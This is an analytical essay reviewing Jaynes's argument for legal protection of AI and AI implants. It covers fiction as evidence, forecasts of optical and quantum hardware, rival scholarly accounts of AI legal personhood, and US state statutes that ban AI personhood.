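Jaynes supports the claim about influence with the examples of *Star Trek* and the mobile phone, and *Back to the Future* and video calling. Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team behind the first handheld mobile phone in 1973, said on the podcast *Living in the Future* that the idea came long before *Star Trek*, and that if a fictional character inspired it, it was Dick Tracy, the comic-strip detective who wore a radio watch. BGR's *Star Trek Played A Critical Role In The Invention Of Mobile Phones*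 reports instead that Cooper named the series as an inspiration. The dates partly support his denial, since AT&T's Bell System had the idea of cellular telephony in 1947 and *Star Trek* began in 1966. Video calling is a worse example because AT&T demonstrated its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, 25 years before the video call in *Back to the Future Part II*.

Fiction influences developers, though perhaps in a more worrying way than Jaynes describes. He suggests that the more controversial technologies have stayed in fiction because the stories show how they affect people. In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) describe developers who borrow technologies from stories without the stories' criticism of them. Their examples include makers of AI assistants who openly referred to *Her*, a film about a lonely man who falls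 in love with his operating system. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert also repeat the story that *Star Trek* inspired the mobile phone.

### Fiction as social evidence

The claim about simulated reactions matters more to the legal argument, because nobody has yet observed people living with the implants Jaynes imagines. In *Sword Art Online*, ten thousand players are trapped in a virtual reality game, and the headset kills anyone whose character dies. Some players hunt the others anyway. Jaynes infers that some real people would do the same in similar circumstances. But the fictional players kill because Kawahara wrote them that way. The inference is plausible because people kill each other's characters in ordinary online games. Nobody gets hurt in those games, though, so this is weak evidence about what people would do if the deaths were real.

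Jaynes's other main example, the film *Expelled from Paradise* (2014), works better, and a lawyer can learn from it without treating it as a prediction. In the film, people live as digital minds on a space station, where status depends on how much computer storage they have. The overseers, who seem to be run by AI, archive the heroine indefinitely because she refuses to destroy a peaceful, conscious machine. Jaynes's concern here is AI acting as a judge without human supervision. The case also raises a problem for the essay's view that switching off a machine is not murder, because the overseers do not alter the heroine's mind but may never run it again.

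Jaynes supports his use of fiction by quoting the bioethicist Ari Schick on "science fictionality", a way of thinking in which the imagined future influences the present more and more until the distance between them collapses. But Schick criticises this tendency. In his doctoral dissertation, *Lessons for the Future?* (2014), he argues that ethicists often mistakenly analyse the imagined future itself instead of the expectations that drive research and public debate. He also thinks speculation belongs in reflective bioethics and not in advice to regulators, whereas Jaynes uses it for both.

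*Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement* also defends fiction, arguing that without sociological data, stories are often the best attempt so far to describe life with a new technology. Nobody knows, for example, how people would react to discovering that they were clones. This is a good reason to use stories to find questions, but the answers they suggest may still be wrong, even when nothing better is available.

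People also tend to remember the stories that came true. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* gives the example of Jules Verne, whose 1865 novel has Americans launch three men towards the moon from Florida. The article's author had published a story that seemed to predict fake news on social media, but denies having predicted it. A fair test must also count the misses. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes such a test by Arb Research, which scored hundreds of predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were. They also come from writers trying to be right about the future, whereas a novelist has to tell a good story.

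*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes turning fiction's thought experiments into real experiments. Researchers would put volunteers in simulations of a future technology, vary the details and measure how the volunteers behave. In one existing study, people took orders from a robot boss that the experimenters secretly controlled. The method is limited because volunteers may not behave as future users would, the real technology may differ from the simulation, and society may change before the technology arrives. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least reached a small prototype, and effects that appear quickly.

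By that standard, researchers can't study digital children, but self-learning prosthetics would be a good subject. Researchers could describe the same broken prosthetic limb as property to one group of mock jurors and as part of the wearer's body to another, then compare the damages each group awarded. Jaynes would learn more about the legal treatment of augmented people from that experiment than from *Sword Art Online*.

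### Diamond, light and quantum computers

The hardware argument starts with the heat that silicon chips produce. Cooling them takes energy, and this limits how fast they can run. Jaynes expected diamond semiconductors, which would reduce the heat, to make "fibre-optic" computers possible. These would process information with light instead of electricity, and could make the best machines of 2020 look like those of the early 1990s. He also wanted governments to monitor the spread of such powerful chips for national security.

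Jaynes does not explain why computing with light needs diamond. He suggests moving away from doping, which means adding impurities to a semiconductor to control how it conducts electricity. But pure diamond is an insulator, and engineers can make optical chips from other materials. A harder problem is that beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged, while a computer needs one signal to switch another. Jaynes's only source for the claim that diamond would speed up processing is a *Wired* article by Khan, the inventor whose patent application he also relies on.

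Optical computing had advanced without diamond by April 2025, when the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a silicon processor that used light for the multiplications in neural networks but still depended on electronics for memory and control. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would use light to carry data between AI chips, which is closer to what optical fibre already did. Diamond is used more narrowly, mainly to draw heat away from chips made of other materials. The leading AI models of 2026 still run on electronic silicon chips. Jaynes's call to monitor powerful chips came closer to what happened, although the advanced AI chips whose export to China the United States began restricting in October 2022 were also made of silicon.

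Jaynes's hopes for quantum computing drew on a 2019 experiment with topological superconductivity, a state of matter that might make quantum computers more reliable. Microsoft announced a chip based on it in February 2025, but other physicists disputed whether the company had shown that it worked. Even a reliable quantum computer would be faster than an ordinary one only on certain problems, and there is no good evidence that human-like thought is one of them.

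Genetic algorithms, which produce many versions of a program and keep the most successful, have done better. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applied this kind of selection to code written by a language model and found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps. But the language model itself was trained by a different method, which gradually adjusts its numerical settings.

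The legal argument doesn't depend on this hardware, because what an implant's chips are made of doesn't affect whether it counts as part of its wearer's body. Jaynes uses the forecasts to suggest that lawmakers have little time. But the essay's reason for granting protection was that software writes code its developers never specified, and such software already runs on silicon.

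## Responses from scholars and legislatures

Few scholars seem to have discussed the addendum, and none appears to have published a detailed reply to its argument about implants. *MVP* (2025), a proposal to give conscious AI full civil rights, cites Jaynes once, in a list of thirteen works on whether AI should have such rights. The cited work dates from 2024, so it is neither the essay nor the addendum, and *MVP* takes no position on its claims.

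Other authors discuss AI personhood without drawing on Jaynes. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) lists nine overviews of the debate, none of them by Jaynes. Both it and Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) rely on news reports to describe Sophia's citizenship, the starting point of Jaynes's essay. Their criticism of AI personhood is therefore not a reply to Jaynes, although some of it is relevant to his argument.

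Like the addendum, *MVP* looks for a way to protect AI with little legislation. Jaynes thought implants might make new law unnecessary. *MVP* would amend only the definition of "natural person", extending it to anything capable of consciousness, selfhood and rational agency. Other laws already use the term, so their rights and duties would extend to any AI that qualified. Regulators would have to measure each quality, though, and Jaynes had called consciousness a capricious standard. *MVP* concedes that under a broad theory of consciousness, nobody could lawfully destroy a termite colony.

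### Rival accounts of legal status

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, whose work Jaynes discusses in the 2020 essay, argued against legal personhood for machines in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). The European Parliament had asked the European Commission that year to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. Bryson and her colleagues accept that a legislature could create such a status, but argue that it would be morally unnecessary and would make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

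Chesterman draws on their paper to explain the danger. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any harm it caused, but a car with no assets could not pay. Something similar happened when the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors tried to recover their losses from its member governments, but the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that they could not, because the council was a separate legal person.

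Jaynes's charter lets machines own property, which partly answers the objection that they would have no money to compensate people they harm. But in the essay the machine works so that its developer can recover the investment, and it might have little left for a victim. Bryson and her colleagues would keep people and companies liable for their machines. Jaynes resisted this because courts might punish owners for conduct they never intended. The objection about compensation is weaker against the implant argument. Someone harmed by Ruth's implant could sue Ruth, the accountant in the earlier example, who has a salary and perhaps insurance.

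Chesterman thinks most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He would reconsider if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. In the meantime, he would require developers to keep their code traceable and to have money available to compensate for any harm their systems cause. He also warns that comparing AI with oppressed people risks trivialising the achievement of human rights. The warning applies to Jaynes's comparison of a machine with a child born into slavery, particularly since nobody has shown that Sophia can suffer.

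Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, are more sympathetic to legal status for AI. They expect that treating every future system as an object will make the law incoherent. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and the law allows none of these for an object.

They distinguish two kinds of legal person. A fictional person, such as a company, exists because the law creates it, and the law can dissolve it. A non-fictional person, such as a human being, exists regardless of the law, which only recognises that person. They call this recognition "legal identity", a United Nations term for basic facts such as a name and date of birth, which a civil registry normally records at birth. They consider the two kinds mutually exclusive. They argue that even where a river seems to have become a person, the legal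 person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, which a legislature could abolish without abolishing the river itself.

On this account, Jaynes is wrong to start with citizenship, because non-fictional personhood does not depend on an official act, even if citizenship does. If Sophia is only a machine, a Saudi decree could at most make the robot a fictional person, like a company. A future machine that really was a non-fictional person would be one before any state made it a citizen. Jaynes's charter mixes the two kinds of personhood, because it gives machines rights suited to human beings but makes citizenship the way to get them.

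The distinction also counts against Jaynes's fear that an implant could end its wearer's personhood. Under the United Nations definition, a legal identity ends when the registry issues a death certificate, and Ruth's surgery gives a registrar no reason to issue one. Alexander and her colleagues do not settle which AI systems would qualify for an identity of their own, which is the hardest part of the question.

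### The Idaho and Utah statutes

Jaynes complained in the 2020 essay's abstract that lawmakers had stalled on protecting AI. Several American states have since acted to rule protection out. In March 2022, Idaho enacted the first nonpersonhood statute, a law that forbids recognising AI, and often animals or natural features, as legal persons. It states that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Companies and municipalities keep their existing status.

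The first draft of the bill excluded "animals" from personhood, rather than "nonhuman animals". Humans are animals, and companies are arguably inanimate objects, so the draft could have denied personhood to both. The bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, returned with a corrected version within a week.

Under Utah's more detailed statute of March 2024, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, local governments and the legislature. The statute defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, so it also rules out a status like a company's. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the law in January 2025. A trial court dismissed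 the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

AI was a minor concern in both states. Nichols said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal personhood for farm animals. Her main example about robots was a planned brothel in Texas, where she claimed they were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and Houston had banned the business in 2018. In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks accused environmentalists of using personhood as a weapon. His opponents included campaigners who wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake.

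### Later laws and bills

Liebman points out that before North Dakota's legislators passed their 2023 bill, they replaced its ban on legal personhood for AI with a general definition of "person" for interpreting state laws. The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), however, describes the law as a ban on legal personhood for AI.

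The sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, said he wanted to protect the rights of human beings. He also accused groups such as the World Economic Forum of pushing to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

Tennessee also changed a definition with an April 2026 law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from "person" in the state code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors' reasons had more to do with AI than those given in Idaho. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots running for office, robots appointed as chief executives and deaths linked to AI companions.

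Legislators in twelve states had introduced bills since 2022, but only these four laws were in force by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House had passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

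Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further than Idaho's law by declaring AI non-sentient and barring it from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office, among other things. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, bases it on the religious doctrine that God made only humans in his image. He told reporters that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. Companies aren't human either, but the law treats them as persons.

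*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that many of the bills share nearly identical text and that almost nobody had organised against them. It identifies child safety and human accountability as motives alongside religion, but argues that the bills are unlikely to help with either. A child can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status, and courts can already hold companies responsible.

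The Regulatory Review exaggerates when it argues that each of these laws permanently closes the question of AI personhood. A later legislature can repeal a statute, although AI Frontiers warns that this can be difficult. The laws have little immediate effect because AI had no legal rights to lose. AI Frontiers expects them mainly to stop judges from recognising AI as a person on their own initiative. This matters for the addendum because, without new legislation, Jaynes's implant argument would be most likely to succeed in court.

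### Liebman's criticism

Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah statutes conflict with both leading theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a legal person. Both states forbid cruelty to animals, and Utah lets owners set up trusts for their pets. Liebman concludes that animals there already hold rights, and that the statutes therefore deny personhood to beings that have it. This inference is disputed because a law can protect something without giving it rights, as laws against damaging monuments do. Liebman answers that cruelty laws exist for the animals' own sake.

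Under the other theory, which the legal scholar Visa Kurki developed, personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties. Young children have only some of them, and there is no exact point at which something becomes a person. Liebman argues that this makes the statutes hopelessly vague. He asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property. Jaynes's charter raises the same problem because it includes a right to the parts a machine needs to function. A Utah court would have to decide whether that right alone amounted to legal personhood.

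Liebman also thinks the statutes express a conservative philosophy that resists extending personhood. Across the two states, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for them and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against. This explanation fits laws about animals and lakes better than laws about AI alone. Tennessee's House passed its bill 93 to 2, although Democrats held about a quarter of the seats.

### What the statutes mean for a person with an implant

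Neither the Idaho statute nor the Utah one mentions people with implants. Idaho's stops the state from granting personhood to an AI or an object, but Ruth is a human being who has been a legal person since birth. Utah's list ends with other living things that are not human, which does not cover Ruth because surgery does not change her species. Neither statute changes her legal position, and neither could affect her American citizenship, which depends on federal law.

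Idaho's first draft is the closest these laws have come to what Jaynes feared, because a badly worded category could have accidentally excluded humans. Legislators noticed the mistake within days, but they might be slower to notice one that affected only a few people with unusual implants.

The statutes affect the implant more than they affect Ruth, because they rule out the addendum's strongest claim, that AI inside a citizen could acquire legal status of its own. Idaho's wording leaves a small gap. It forbids granting the status, but Jaynes argued that nobody would have to grant it, so a lawyer could say that the court was only recognising a person who already existed. Utah's statute closes that gap by banning recognition as well.

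The weaker version of the argument, in which the law protects the implant only through Ruth, still holds in both states because neither statute limits her own rights. The AI could keep influencing legal decisions through her without being a legal person.

AI could more easily own property and sue through a company, which would not require surgery. Idaho's statute preserves corporate personhood, and Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, argues that this conflicts with the ban on AI personhood once AI runs the company. According to AI Frontiers, it might be possible to set up a corporation run by AI agents, because the new laws do not address the question.

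The newer bills could affect Jaynes's case of the soldier with the self-learning arm. Jaynes wanted the court to ask whether the arm's software was sentient when no human was at fault. The court could not do so if the law declared all AI non-sentient.

### Jaynes's later work

Jaynes responded to the statutes in 2024 with *Personhood for artificial intelligence?*, a three-page commentary for AI and Society. In the subtitle, Jaynes calls the events in Idaho and Utah "a cautionary tale", which suggests disapproval of the laws but does not show whether Jaynes was more worried about AI or augmented people.

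He had already changed his approach in an article on AI ownership, published online in 2021. In it, he asks whether a human can legally own a self-learning system that is as intelligent as a human or convincingly behaves as if it were. He argues that the international community has effectively banned owning entities that behave with human-like intelligence.

The slavery bans Jaynes has in mind apply only to people. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises powers of ownership. It protects people because they are people, including those with severe cognitive disabilities, regardless of how intelligently they behave. To apply the bans to a machine, Jaynes would first have to show that it is a person, which is the point in dispute.

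The addendum required a non-biological intelligence system to develop consciousness or sentience. In the later ownership article, a convincing display of intelligence might be enough. A court could observe this more easily, but this test would also protect systems that only imitate a mind.

The article also creates a problem for the implant argument, which relied on the citizen's claim to own the implanted system. If owning a sufficiently intelligent system is unlawful, Ruth would lose that claim once her implant became advanced enough to deserve protection.
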